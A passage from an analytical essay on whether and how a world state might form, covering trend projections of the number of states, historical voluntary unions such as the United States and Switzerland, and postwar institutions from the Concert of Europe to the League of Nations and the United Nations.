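| Projection | What it extends | Single state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll | Size of the largest empires | 2200 (even odds) |
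| Carneiro | Number of political units | 2300 |
| Marano | Area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Taagepera | Effective number | 3800 by area, 4300 by population |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number | 3700 by area, 5000 by population |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Share of the largest state | 4400 by area, 5300 by population |

### Why area and population give different dates

A state that held all the land would also govern all the people, so both curves should reach one in the same year. Their projected dates, 3700 and 5000, are 1,300 years apart, so the data give only a rough estimate of the date.

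Early states formed where people were already crowded together, such as the Nile valley and northern China. A state with little of the world's land could have a large share of its people, so the population-based number of states was much lower than the area-based one from the start. It had less far to fall, so its curve is flatter, and a small error in the slope moves the end point a long way. In the 1997 population formula, changing the slope from 0.0008 to 0.0009 moves the projected date of a single state from about 4300 to about 3800.

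The population curve also shows no lasting fall after the year 100. According to Taagepera, the effective number by population had fallen to about 5 by then, was about 5 again after 1800, and had risen to 15 by 1995. The curve's downward slope therefore comes mostly from the three thousand years before 100. China accounts for much of the rise after 1800. Its present territory held 37 per cent of humanity in 1800 but only 21 per cent in 1995, because populations elsewhere had grown faster.

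Land became more concentrated over the same period, partly because states claimed places where hardly anyone lived. Siberia, the Canadian tundra and the Australian desert give a state a lot of area but very little power. Taagepera points out that this kind of growth is almost over. No unclaimed land is left outside Antarctica, so a state could set a new record for area only by taking land from other states.

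Taagepera and Nemčok propose a "square root law", under which the population-based number tends to be the square root of the area-based one. It works as a long-run average. For 1995, however, an area-based number of 24 would give a population-based number of about 5, a third of the actual figure.

### More states since 1820

Papanikos (2026), in *The Long Run Trend in Sovereign State Proliferation*, counts 36 sovereign states in 1820 and 195 in 2020. He explains the rise by arguing that a population forms its own state when it expects to gain more from self-government than it would pay for an administration and an army. Richer and better-educated populations can afford these more easily and also want more say in how they are governed.

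To test this, he combined income per head, literacy and human rights into an index of development. Once he took the index into account, time alone no longer explained the growing number of states. Even then, the number rose faster after 1960, which he attributes to decolonisation and new international norms favouring self-determination. But he has only 21 observations, one per decade, and he accepts that they cannot prove cause and effect.

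His starting figure also looks too low, because he follows present-day country borders and so leaves out many states that were later absorbed into larger ones. The German Confederation alone had nearly forty member states in 1820, more than his total for the world. A fuller count would probably show the number of states falling during the nineteenth century, as Germany and Italy unified and European empires took over African and Asian kingdoms, and then rising steeply in the twentieth.

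The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore offered a different explanation in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997) and later work. A large country can spread the cost of its army and government over more taxpayers, and its firms have a large home market. But its citizens are more varied, so more of them have to live with policies they dislike. Free trade reduces the advantages of size because a small country's firms can sell abroad, and peace reduces them further because a large army matters less. As trade and peace spread, independence becomes practical for more regions.

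This theory complicates the argument from trend, because a global authority that guaranteed peace and open markets would make small states safer and richer, and the number of states might rise under it. The number of states is therefore weak evidence of how much authority exists above them. The theory also implies that a return to closed markets and frequent war would favour large states again.

The recent rise does not by itself break Taagepera's trend by area. In 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, the effective number fell to 9, its lowest ever. His formula gives about 34 for that year, so the world was unusually concentrated. Decolonisation and the Soviet collapse brought it back towards the long-run curve, and by 1995 the actual number was 24, close to the formula's 29 or so. The trend by population fits less well, since the formula gives about 6 for 1995 and the actual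 number was 15.

### How states grew

Carneiro said in the 2005 interview that "Societies never voluntarily give up their sovereignty". This claim is too strong even for the villages he studied. *Political Integration without Warfare* (2012) agrees with him that rule over several communities has mostly begun with conquest or the threat of it, but disputes that independent communities are constantly at war with outsiders. Widdowson, in *Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution*, cites a comparison of many societies in which plunder was common among villages but conquest was almost absent. He suggests that people tired of raids may have accepted a common authority to settle their disputes.

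The evidence for conquest is better for large empires. Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, argue that war favours larger groups because they tend to win. In their computer simulation of villages on a hexagonal grid, the leading village of each group decides every year whether to attack its weakest neighbour, and the villages directly under it decide whether to break away. Even the largest groups controlled a tiny part of the map when war was rare, but when it was frequent, groups with six or more levels of authority conquered large areas and later fell apart. But groups in the simulation can grow only by conquest, so it cannot show whether peaceful union would have worked as well.

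Peter Turchin also listed the 65 states that covered more than a million square kilometres at their peak before 1800. More than 90 per cent of them arose in or next to the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi, where farmers faced nomadic herders. China was unified fourteen times, all but once from the north, near the steppe. Nobody has systematic records of how intense ancient wars were, so he and Gavrilets use frontiers between very different cultures as a proxy for intense warfare. War may not fully explain the pattern, because open grassland is easy for cavalry to cross and thinly populated, which would also help to produce empires with large territories.

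Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues, in *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, find that the largest states grew in jumps. For most of history, the size of the largest state in a region fluctuated around a typical level, but occasionally a much larger state appeared. They call this an "upsweep" if the new size became normal and a "surge" if it did not last. In the network of states that began in Mesopotamia and Egypt, they count five upsweeps: the Akkadian and Egyptian, the West Asian and Mediterranean, the Islamic, the Mongol, and the modern European. The Mongol case looks more like a surge by their definition, because the empire reached 24 million square kilometres in 1309, by Taagepera's measurements, and its largest piece after the break-up of 1310 covered 11 million.

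Most of the jumps happened when a state on the edge of a region conquered the older powers at its centre, as Persia and the Islamic caliphate did. In the modern jump, European powers built empires overseas but failed to conquer one another. Chase-Dunn (2005), in *Upward Sweeps in The Historical Evolution of World-Systems*, attributes this to capitalism. The Dutch, the British and the Americans each led the system through trade and finance, and had the means to stop rivals such as Napoleon from uniting its core by force. Chase-Dunn still expects a world state eventually, but the kind of conquest behind most earlier jumps has not succeeded among the leading powers for four centuries.

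Better communication also helped reduce the number of states. *More People and Yet Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) links the three main phases of empire growth to the speed of messages, which depended first on runners, then on riders and finally on inventions such as the telegraph. Further gains in speed can have little effect, because a message already crosses the world in less than a second.

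### Beyond the largest empire

The British Empire, the largest ever by area, held about 26 per cent of the land outside Antarctica, so a projection to 100 per cent goes far beyond the data. An empire with a quarter of the world can still grow by taking land from weak neighbours, but one with three quarters would have to absorb the strongest remaining states, and if Waltz is right, they would combine against it.

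Turchin and Gavrilets add that large societies have always held together against outsiders. A world state would have no outsiders, so they expect it would quickly split. But this is also an extrapolation, because every state on record has had foreign enemies, who may have held it together but also helped rebels and invaded when it was weak. Nobody has observed how a state fares without both effects.

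The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. Taagepera's area formula accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in the data, but it is an exponential curve, so it continues to fall below one state and gives half a state for the year 4140. In earlier work he had fitted the size of the largest empire with an S-shaped curve that levels off as it approaches the world's total land area. That curve rises so slowly near the top that he expected no stable empire of almost worldwide size within a thousand years. The exponential curve's close fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because empires often last from one century to the next, so the data points are not independent.

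Larger states have not lasted longer either. Among 78 large states that had risen and fallen, Taagepera found that the median stayed above half its peak size for 130 years, and that this duration did not increase over five millennia. Even if one state briefly covered the world, the record gives no reason to expect it to last as long as a singleton would need to.

The trend is most useful for checking claims about how soon a world state will form. The area-based numbers have always stayed within a factor of ten of Taagepera's curve, and the lower edge of that band reaches one state around the year 2600. Wendt's guess of a world state within 100 to 200 years is about four centuries earlier. To justify that date, he would have to identify something that will make states merge much faster than they have in the past 5,000 years.

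## When have independent states merged by consent?

Conquest built most of the large states in history, but a few states have given up their independence by agreement. In *Uniting States* (2011), the political scientist Joseph Parent looked for voluntary unions, which he defined as cases where states freely surrender their autonomy and become a single state. He left out unions between a large state and a small one because he thought they must involve coercion. He found four cases: the United States, Switzerland, the union of Sweden and Norway, and Gran Colombia, a republic in the north of South America. Parent concluded that states unite only out of fear of other states, and only as a last resort.

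### Why not just form an alliance?

*Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union* (Schwartz 2019) sets out Parent's conditions for states to merge by consent. The states must face a threat of the right intensity that has no foreseeable end and endangers them about equally.

The intensity of a threat matters because uniting helps two states defend themselves only if the attacker is too strong for each alone but not for both together. Suppose two neighbours can each field 40,000 soldiers. Each could cope alone with an attacker who has 30,000, and even their joint army would be hopeless against 200,000. They gain from combining only if the attacker's strength is in between, such as 60,000. In June 1940, two days after German troops entered Paris, Churchill's government offered France a complete union with Britain. The French cabinet would not accept it, and France asked for an armistice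 the next day.

An alliance would also put 80,000 soldiers in the field on paper, and neither state would have to dissolve itself. But when war comes, each ally decides whether to send its army, and it may keep its troops at home or make a separate peace. The other ally might accept that risk in a short war, but if the danger never ends, its partner has a new chance to back out every year. A union removes the choice by creating one treasury and one command, though each state must then trust whoever controls them. Parent holds that only an indefinite threat gives states a strong enough reason to unite.

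The states must also face a roughly equal threat, because a safer state has less to gain from giving up its independence. Unequal power can also be an obstacle. Byun (2021) argues that weaker states are slow to cooperate on regional defence when they expect a stronger neighbour to gain most of the added military power.

Parent thinks that even with the right kind of threat, a union needs a crisis to make the danger obvious and leaders who can win over the people whose agreement they need. Leaders can use the media, the army and their control over political procedure, including who takes part in the negotiations.

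### The United States, 1781–1790

The thirteen American states had fought Britain together, but the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, left them close to independent. Each state had one vote in Congress. Congress could declare war and make treaties, but it could not tax anyone or regulate trade. It asked the states for money but could not make them pay. Any amendment needed the consent of all thirteen. When Congress proposed a 5 per cent duty on imports to pay its war debts, Rhode Island's refusal blocked the plan in 1782, and New York's conditions blocked a second version in 1786.

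Congress stopped paying interest on its debt to France in 1785. Britain still held forts on American soil, and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American boats. The army that Congress authorised in 1784 had 700 men.

The states had war debts of their own, and some taxed heavily to pay them. In August 1786, farmers in western Massachusetts who could not pay their taxes and debts began to close the courts by force. Daniel Shays, a retired officer, led the rising. Deudney (1995) notes in *The Philadelphian system* that the state's militia refused to suppress it. Congress could not raise troops in time, so wealthy merchants in Boston paid for an army, which scattered the rebels early in 1787. Deudney also notes that the rising rallied support for a stronger central government.

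The rebellion strengthened a movement for reform that had already begun. Virginia and Maryland met in 1785 to settle the use of the Potomac River, and delegates from five states met at Annapolis in September 1786 to discuss trade. The Annapolis meeting called for a general convention only about two weeks after the court closures began. Congress endorsed the idea the following February, after months of unrest.

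Fifty-five delegates from every state except Rhode Island met behind closed doors in Philadelphia from May to September 1787. Their instructions were to revise the Articles, but they wrote a new constitution. James Madison had spent the previous year studying the failures of earlier leagues, and Virginia's delegates arrived with a plan that drew on his work. The convention was divided over state sovereignty, which Legomsky (2025) emphasises in his account of the debates in *The Origins of American Federalism*. Large states wanted seats in proportion to population, while small ones wanted to keep their equal vote. The delegates gave each side one chamber of Congress. As a concession to the South, they also counted three-fifths of enslaved people towards the seats of the states that held them.

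The Virginia Plan would have let the union use force against a disobedient state. Madison began to doubt this idea within days, because an attack on a state would look more like war than punishment. The convention instead gave the new government power over individuals. A federal customs officer could now collect duties from a merchant in Boston whether or not the Massachusetts legislature approved. This removed a large part of the commitment problem, since the union no longer depended on thirteen states keeping their promises to pay.

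The constitution allowed Congress to tax, borrow, regulate foreign and interstate trade, raise an army and navy, and call out the state militias against invasion or rebellion. The states could no longer coin money or make treaties, and they needed Congress's consent to tax imports. Federal law prevailed over state law. The states kept their militias, their courts and most everyday government.

The framers also changed the rules for approval so that nine specially elected state conventions would be enough to start the new government. The Articles had required the approval of all thirteen legislatures. Supporters argued their case in the newspapers, most famously in the essays now known as *The Federalist*. The votes were close in several large states: 187 to 168 in Massachusetts, 89 to 79 in Virginia and 30 to 27 in New York. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, then ratified by 34 to 32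 after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off its trade.

Parent's theory explains part of this. The United States was weak, with two European empires on its borders. But *The Federalist* also warned that separate American states would end up at war with one another, and Shays's rebellion, an uprising of debtors, was a threat from inside a state. All three dangers were reasons to unite, so the American case cannot show that foreign enemies alone would have been enough.

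### A state or a system of states?

Deudney calls the American union of 1787 to 1861 a "negarchy", a structure of mutual restraints designed to prevent both war between the members and despotism at the centre. He thinks it was neither a state, because it had no monopoly on legitimate violence, nor a system of independent states, because its members had too little autonomy to count as sovereign. The balance of power survived inside the union, where North and South paired the admission of free and slave states to keep their votes in the Senate even. When Minnesota and Oregon both entered as free states in the late 1850s, the South looked unable to restore the balance without new territory in the Caribbean.

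The political scientist William Riker, by contrast, considered the United States politically centralised from its founding, according to Volden (2004) in *Origin, Operation, and Significance*. The constitution supports Riker on legal powers, because Congress could tax and legislate without asking the states. Deudney has the better case on force, because nobody had settled whether a state could leave, and eleven states tried to in 1860 and 1861. Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova (2004), in *Designing Federalism*, point out that only a civil war established the supremacy of federal over state law. They argue that no constitution can enforce its own clauses, so a federation lasts only if politicians have reasons of their own to uphold it. After seventy years, a large part of the American leadership no longer had such reasons. The union had begun by consent, but an army preserved it in a war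 that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

Deudney suggests that the early American union could be a model for governing nuclear weapons, although he accepts that it depended partly on its circumstances. An ocean separated it from the great powers, and its members had inherited similar laws and institutions from the British Empire. The world's nuclear powers lack this shared background, and they can reach one another with missiles in about half an hour.

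### Switzerland after the civil war of 1847

The Swiss cantons had been allies for centuries. Under a treaty of 1815 they kept their own troops, coins and customs duties, and sent delegates to a common assembly, the Diet. Liberals wanted a stronger central government, but their draft of a federal constitution failed in 1833. Quarrels over religion then deepened the divide. In December 1845 seven Catholic cantons formed a defensive league, the Sonderbund. A liberal majority in the Diet voted to dissolve it in July 1847. The league refused, and the Diet's army defeated it in less than a month, in a war that killed about a hundred people.

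A committee of the Diet wrote a new constitution in under two months in early 1848, modelling its two-chamber legislature on the American Congress. The federal government took over foreign policy, customs, coinage and the post, and could raise an army from cantonal contingents. The cantons kept their schools, police and direct taxes. Fifteen and a half cantons approved the constitution and six and a half rejected it (half-cantons have half a vote), but it then applied to all of them. In Lucerne, which had led the losing side, officials counted citizens who had stayed at home as votes in favour.

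The Swiss had long worried about foreign powers. Austria, France and Prussia sympathised with the Sonderbund and claimed a say in Swiss affairs because they had guaranteed the settlement of 1815. But the war ended before they could intervene, and the revolutions of 1848 kept them busy at home. The Swiss therefore founded their federation when the outside threat was unusually weak. Parent's theory may explain why many of them wanted a stronger centre, but the liberals' victory in the civil war better explains why they got one in 1848.

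### Two unions that broke up

Denmark, on the losing side of the Napoleonic wars, ceded Norway to the king of Sweden in January 1814. The Norwegians declared independence and wrote a constitution. Sweden invaded in July, and after less than three weeks of fighting Norway agreed to negotiate. It accepted the Swedish king and kept its constitution, parliament and army. *The United Kingdoms of Norway and Sweden and the United Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2019) describes the result as "a loose personal union" whose king, Charles XIV John, tried to blend two formally equal nations. He had little success. Norway's parliament dissolved the union in 1905 after a dispute over separate consuls, and Sweden accepted the separation without a war.

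Simón Bolívar and his allies founded Gran Colombia in 1819, during their war of independence from Spain. It united what are now Venezuela, Colombia, Panama and Ecuador under a centralised government. The port of Guayaquil, in Ecuador, voted to join in 1822, with Bolívar's troops already in the city. Spain lost its last large army in South America in 1824, and Venezuela and Ecuador left the union in 1830. Gran Colombia fits well with Parent's expectation that a union will collapse when internal threats outweigh external ones.

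All four of Parent's cases involved some coercion, such as the threat to Rhode Island's trade or Sweden's invasion of Norway. There is very little historical evidence of states merging without any pressure.

### Riker's federal bargain

Riker had published a broader theory in 1964, in which federations come from a bargain between politicians. Those who offer the bargain want to enlarge their territory without conquest, usually to meet a military threat or prepare for further expansion. Those who accept it give up some independence in return for protection from the threat or a share of the gains from expansion. Wikisum's *Riker*, unsigned student notes on his 1975 restatement, reports that he came to count serious internal threats as well as external ones. This change makes the theory easier to reconcile with the rebellion in Massachusetts, but also harder to refute, because most governments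 face a serious threat at home or abroad.

Riker tested his theory mostly on federations that had formed, and found a threat or an opportunity behind each. To show that these conditions produce federations, he would also have to count the many threatened states that never federated. Western Europe's governments, for example, faced a powerful Soviet Union for forty years and relied on an alliance, NATO, rather than federating.

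Riker also noticed that the members of every federation since 1787 had some earlier association, such as belonging to the same empire. He saw no logical reason for this to be necessary, but the pattern fits the two lasting unions in Parent's sample, the United States and Switzerland. Before they merged, the American states had sent delegates to one Congress since 1774, and the Swiss cantons had shared a Diet for centuries.

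### The union of Egypt and Syria

Schwartz objects that Parent left out valid cases, and examines one of them, the United Arab Republic that Egypt and Syria formed in February 1958. Syria had had four military coups in the previous nine years. In 1957 the United States and its allies convinced themselves that Syria was about to become a Soviet satellite, and Turkey massed 50,000 troops on the border. The Ba'ath, a socialist party that wanted Arab unity, had only 20 of the 142 seats in Syria's parliament and feared the Communists would overtake it.

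Syria's Ba'ath leaders encouraged sympathetic army officers to seek a union with Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. The officers decided to fly to Egypt before they informed the rest of their government. Nasser had never visited Syria and had said union was many years away. But he feared a communist takeover there, and refusing would have damaged him because he had built his reputation on Arab unity. He accepted on condition that the union be total, that every party except his own dissolve, and that the Syrian army leave politics. Syrian politicians disliked these terms but did not dare oppose a union the public wanted. Officially, 99.9 per cent of voters approved the union in a referendum, though Schwartz suspects this figure is somewhat inflated.

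Schwartz concludes that a union between unequal states can be voluntary, since Syria, the weaker state, asked for this one. He also finds causes besides external enemies, because Syria's leaders wanted protection from rivals at home and politicians on both sides had careers to protect. He agrees with Parent that foreign threats, a crisis and manoeuvring by leaders all mattered, but admits that one case cannot show which cause matters most.

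If the union of Sweden and Norway counts as voluntary, it is hard to exclude that of Egypt and Syria, though Parent could argue that Egypt in effect annexed Syria. Sweden had more than twice Norway's population in 1814 and had just invaded it. A looser rule would admit other unions, such as that of Tanganyika and Zanzibar, which formed Tanzania in 1964 after a revolution in Zanzibar and are still united. By leaving out unequal partners, Parent also made it more likely that the remaining states would be about equally vulnerable, one of the things he set out to show.

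A sample of four would prove little even without this problem. If a shared foreign threat caused four in five voluntary unions, four unions picked at random would all fit Parent's theory about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). If it caused half of them, all four would fit about 6 per cent of the time. The sample therefore supports the claim that foreign threats are a common cause of union, but not the claim that states unite voluntarily only in response to them. The Syrian case counts against that stronger claim.

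| Union | Shock beforehand | Earlier design | Authority at the centre | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unpaid debts and rebellion, 1785–87 | Virginia's plan | Taxes, trade, army; states keep militias | Survived secession by force |
| Switzerland | Civil war, 1847 | Failed draft of 1832–33; American model | Foreign policy, customs, coinage | Still exists |
| Sweden and Norway | Napoleonic wars and invasion, 1814 | Norway's new constitution | King and foreign policy | Norway left in 1905 |
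| Gran Colombia | War against Spain | Bolívar's plans | Most powers | Broke up in 1830 |
| Egypt and Syria | Syrian crisis, 1957 | Proposals for a federation, which Nasser rejected | Nearly all powers | Syria left in 1961 |

Every one of these unions followed a shock. The two that gave the central government the most power at the start, Gran Colombia and the United Arab Republic, were also the shortest-lived. Their members may have been badly matched anyway, but their quick breakup is still a warning against trying to create a complete world government in one step.

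### A union with no outside enemy

Parent describes unification as "extreme balancing behavior against other states", but a union of all states would have no other states to balance against. Turchin and Gavrilets argued that a world state would soon split because it would have no outsiders. Parent's theory implies that states would not agree to create one in the first place. According to Wikisum, Riker likewise predicted that a global federation would not form without a significant threat. He said the same of the European Community, which has since gained considerable common authority without such a threat, so his prediction about the world may also be too strict.

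The Spectator's *Factors of Cohesion* argued in June 1943 that fear of an obvious common danger was holding the wartime partners together, and that victory would remove that danger. The danger of world anarchy would remain, but it was less vivid. Within five years the Soviet Union and its Western allies had become rivals.

A union might instead begin with part of the world and grow. The American journalist Clarence Streit proposed an Atlantic union modelled on the American founding, to stand against Nazi Germany and later the Soviet Union. Such a union would have an enemy to unite against at first, but as it took in more countries, the outsiders would become fewer and weaker, and its members would have less reason to accept its burdens. To cover the whole world, it would also eventually have to absorb its main rival, and a rival strong enough to justify the union could probably refuse to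 join.

States could also unite because they fear one another. This was a motive in America, where supporters of the constitution expected separate states to build standing armies and fight as European states did. It is the closest precedent for a world union, but an imperfect one, because Americans also feared foreign powers. They expected Britain and Spain to exploit any war between the states, so each fear reinforced the other.

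Most dangers other than an enemy lack at least one of the features that Parent requires for a merger. Climate change has no clear end, but it harms some countries far more than others. An asteroid on course for the Earth could threaten everyone equally, but only until a known date, and a joint space mission would be an easier way to deal with it than a merger of states.

States also have different incentives when the danger is climate change or a pandemic rather than an enemy. A state that stays out of a defensive union has to face the enemy alone, whereas one that stays out of a climate agreement still benefits when others cut their emissions, so it has a reason to leave the cuts to them. A single command is valuable against an enemy, who can bribe one ally or attack the weakest, but climate change and pandemics involve no enemy who could use such tactics. States can often handle these dangers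 through a treaty on one subject and keep their independence in everything else.

Technologies that let a small group anywhere kill millions of people, such as engineered diseases, come closer to replacing an enemy as a reason to unite. The danger would be lasting and would threaten every country, and one careless government could expose all the rest. It would resemble the internal threats that worried Massachusetts in 1786 and Syria in 1957. Governments might then accept common inspectors and police with power over laboratories. They would be giving up a lot of authority, though much less than in a merger, and the arrangement would work only if every country with advanced laboratories took part. The other American states could push Rhode Island into their union by threatening its trade, but they would have had far less leverage over a large state with nuclear weapons.

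## Do great wars produce new world orders?

States have also built common bodies without merging. The most ambitious were the League of Nations and the United Nations, which Bostrom attributes to the trauma of the two world wars. The timing fits this explanation, since the League began work in January 1920, fourteen months after the armistice, and fifty governments signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, seven weeks after Germany surrendered. But trauma is only one possible cause, because officials had drafted much of both designs during the fighting, and each war left the winners far stronger than the losers.

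### Why victors limit their own power

The political scientist Ikenberry puts more weight on power in *After Victory* (2000). A state that wins a great war suddenly gains power over other states and has three choices: dominate them, go home and leave them to their disputes, or build an order they will accept. To win their acceptance, it must convince them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. Ikenberry argues that victors have increasingly done this by joining institutions that restrain them along with everyone else. In return, the other states accept rules that favour the victor and will still hold after its lead has shrunk.

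Such a bargain can benefit both sides. Suppose that a victor and its weaker partners divide 100 units of wealth in each of two periods, and that quarrelling over the shares costs each side 10 per period. The victor can take 80 in the first period but only 40 in the second, because the others are catching up. If they quarrel, the victor gets 100 in total (70, then 30) and the others get 60 (10, then 50). If they fix the shares at 60 and 40 for both periods and stop quarrelling, the victor gets 120 and the others get 80. But in the second period the others could break the deal and get 50 instead of 40, even after the cost of quarrelling. A victor that foresees this will take all it can at the start. This is the commitment problem again, so the bargain works only if the institutions are hard to escape.

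Ikenberry thinks two conditions make a lasting bargain more likely. One is a large gap in power, which gives the victor more to offer and weaker states more to fear. The other is democracy, because outsiders can see how a democratic government makes decisions and can lobby it. The peace settlements of 1648 and 1713 relied on dividing and balancing power. Leading states turned to institutions in 1815, went further in 1919 and further still in 1945, when the United States had an enormous lead in power and most of its partners were democracies. Even then, he says, the United States tried to bind its partners while keeping as much freedom of action as possible for itself.

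Three settlements are a small sample for establishing a trend. *Pushing Restraint*, a review of the book in The National Interest, also points out that Ikenberry studies the priorities he finds in the settlements, not the process of making peace. That process matters a good deal, since a few votes in one legislature changed the result in 1919.

### The Concert of Europe

The wars that followed the French Revolution lasted, with short breaks, from 1792 to 1815. Parts of the peace settlement were ready before the fighting ended. In 1805 the British prime minister, William Pitt, sent Russia a sketch of a redrawn Europe with a general guarantee of its borders, and Lord Castlereagh worked from it as foreign secretary in 1814. In March 1814, while Napoleon was still fighting, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia promised not to make peace separately and to keep their alliance for at least twenty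 years. No great powers had made such a long commitment before, according to Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*. The four powers agreed in November 1815 to hold regular meetings, and admitted France in 1818.

Lascurettes describes the resulting Concert of Europe as an agreement among the leaders of the great powers that they alone would manage the continent's affairs, and that none of them would change a border without consulting the others. They also agreed to meet to settle disputes and to favour conservative governments over revolutionary ones. The Concert had no permanent staff and almost no written procedure. Small states lost influence over their own affairs, but the great powers gave up none of their own authority. A proposal for a general security guarantee failed because, Ikenberry argues, undemocratic rulers could not bind themselves.

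The Concert may not have needed any authority to keep the peace. Slantchev's *Territory and Commitment* (2005) argues that the division of land at Vienna was enough. Each strong state received a share that roughly matched its military power, so it had little to gain from war. Any state that tried to make a large change to the map would also have hurt enough other powers to provoke a response it could not defeat. Humphreys's *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics* objects that this undervalues the new norms that leaders shared. But the great powers stayed at peace with one another for three decades after the regular congresses ended, which fits Slantchev's view that the peace did not depend on an organisation.

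The congress system broke down in 1822 because its members disagreed about revolutions. Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to suppress them in other countries, and Britain refused to take part. The powers still met when a crisis arose, and Defence-in-Depth's *The Concert of Europe* (2014) counts 26 meetings between 1818 and 1913. After Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, for example, the powers negotiated its independence and agreed that any change to the new arrangement would need the approval of all five (encyclopedia article *Concert of Europe*).

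Britain and France went to war with Russia in 1854, and wars over the unification of Italy and Germany followed. Historians have often blamed nationalism and liberalism for the Concert's decline, while Slantchev points to the loss of credible threats to enforce the settlement. Russia's behaviour supports his explanation. Russia helped Austria crush a Hungarian revolt in 1849, but after Austria sided against it in the Crimean War, it stood aside while Prussia defeated Austria in 1866. In July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed a conference on the quarrel between Austria and Serbia, but no rule obliged Germany to attend, and it declined.

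### The League of Nations

Plans for a permanent peace organisation were older than the First World War. Twenty-six governments met at The Hague in 1899 and founded a Permanent Court of Arbitration, which was really a list of arbitrators whom states could use if both sides agreed. Forty-four governments met there in 1907, but Germany and several others blocked a general treaty to make arbitration compulsory. The governments expected to hold a third conference around 1915.

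Private groups took up the work when war broke out. In Britain, a circle around Lord Bryce, a former ambassador to Washington, drafted a plan for states to act together against any member that went to war without first submitting its dispute to outside settlement. Americans with similar ideas founded the League to Enforce Peace in 1915, led by former president William Taft. Governments followed in 1918. A British committee under Lord Phillimore wrote a draft treaty, and a French committee under Léon Bourgeois proposed an international army, which Britain and the United States later rejected. When President Woodrow Wilson's commission met in Paris in February 1919, it had so much to work from that it produced a full draft of the League of Nations Covenant in eleven days.

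Under the Covenant, members had to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and then wait three months after the ruling before going to war. If a member broke this rule, the others were supposed to cut off trade with it at once. But the members kept almost all their authority. Nearly every important decision needed a unanimous vote, the Council could only recommend military action, and in 1921 the Assembly, where all members sat, resolved that each government would decide for itself whether another had broken the Covenant.

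The United States never joined the League. The Covenant was part of the peace treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader there, wanted a reservation stating that the United States had no duty to defend other members unless Congress agreed in each case. Wilson told his supporters to reject the treaty in that form. In the final vote, in March 1920, the treaty with Lodge's reservations won 49 votes to 35, seven short of two-thirds. Ikenberry concludes that a bargain was within reach, and that Wilson's stubbornness and his poor use of American power did much to prevent it. This is plausible, but the bargain would have left every decision about force to Congress, so American membership might have changed less than its supporters hoped.

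The League did settle some disputes between weak states. When Greek troops invaded Bulgaria in 1925, the Council told them to leave, and Greece withdrew and paid compensation. Restraining Japan was much harder. In September 1931 Japanese officers staged an explosion on a railway in Manchuria and used it as an excuse to seize the region from China. The Council voted thirteen to one to call on Japan to withdraw, but the resolution had no legal force because Japan voted against it. A League commission took a year to report, and the Assembly then refused to recognise Japan's conquest. No country imposed sanctions, and Japan announced that it would leave the League.

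Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and this time about fifty members agreed to restrict trade with Italy. But they left oil off the list, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Britain and France did not want to drive Mussolini towards Hitler or fight a war over Ethiopia. Italian troops took the capital in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions that July. A majority vote would have removed the legal obstacle over Manchuria, but sanctions can fail even when nearly every member votes for them, as they did over Ethiopia.

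### From the Atlantic Charter to San Francisco

The planners of the 1940s had seen the League fail, and they started early. In August 1941, before the United States had entered the war, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill referred in the Atlantic Charter to a future "permanent system of general security". The State Department set up a planning committee after Pearl Harbor. In Moscow in 1943, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China declared that they would found a world organisation. Roosevelt first imagined them as "Four Policemen", each keeping order in its own region. According to Lascurettes, Roosevelt used the Concert of Europe as a guide, whereas Wilson had wanted the League to be its opposite.

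Officials from the four powers met at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, from August to October 1944. They agreed on a General Assembly of all members, a Security Council dominated by the great powers, a court and a secretariat. They could not agree on whether a great power should be able to veto decisions about a dispute it was involved in. Roosevelt, Churchill and Joseph Stalin agreed at Yalta in February 1945 that such a power would have to abstain from votes on settling the dispute peacefully but could still veto enforcement.

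The San Francisco conference opened in April. Smaller states won a larger role for the Economic and Social Council, and Latin American governments helped secure an explicit right of collective self-defence. Many delegations disliked the veto, but an Australian proposal to weaken it failed by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft to warn the other delegates that defeating the veto would destroy the whole Charter. The delegates signed the Charter on 26 June, while Japan was still fighting and three weeks before the first atomic test.

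The Security Council has powers that the League's Council lacked. It can decide that a situation threatens peace, order every member to impose sanctions, and authorise war. Members must carry out its decisions even if they have no seat on the Council. It originally needed seven votes out of eleven and now needs nine out of fifteen, so a small group of governments can bind 193. This was a transfer of authority, and most states accepted it. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a decision. The Charter also called for members to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal, but no state has ever signed one.

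The veto keeps the Council from being a singleton, because each of these five states can block action against itself or any ally it chooses to protect. The other members cannot remove the veto on their own, because each of the five must ratify any amendment to the Charter. In June 1950 the Council could call for the defence of South Korea against the Soviet-backed North only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

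Without the veto, the United Nations would probably not have included both superpowers. Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state, later wrote that the United States would not have stayed for a day without one. The Soviet Union demanded an even broader veto than the Americans did, because its leaders worried that they would be in a minority. It had lost about 27 million people, compared with about 400,000 for the United States, so it should have been more willing to accept a strong council if suffering made governments willing to give up sovereignty.

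### Bretton Woods

Planning for the world economy also began in 1941, as the historian Martin Daunton describes in his 2021 Gresham College lecture, *The Great Depression and ‘Embedded Liberalism’*. In Britain, John Maynard Keynes started work that September after seeing a German plan to settle Europe's trade through an office in Berlin. He thought Germany would use it to exploit its neighbours, but that an honest version was what the Allies needed. Harry Dexter White, at the US Treasury, began his own plan in December and could adapt his earlier work on a bank for the Americas.

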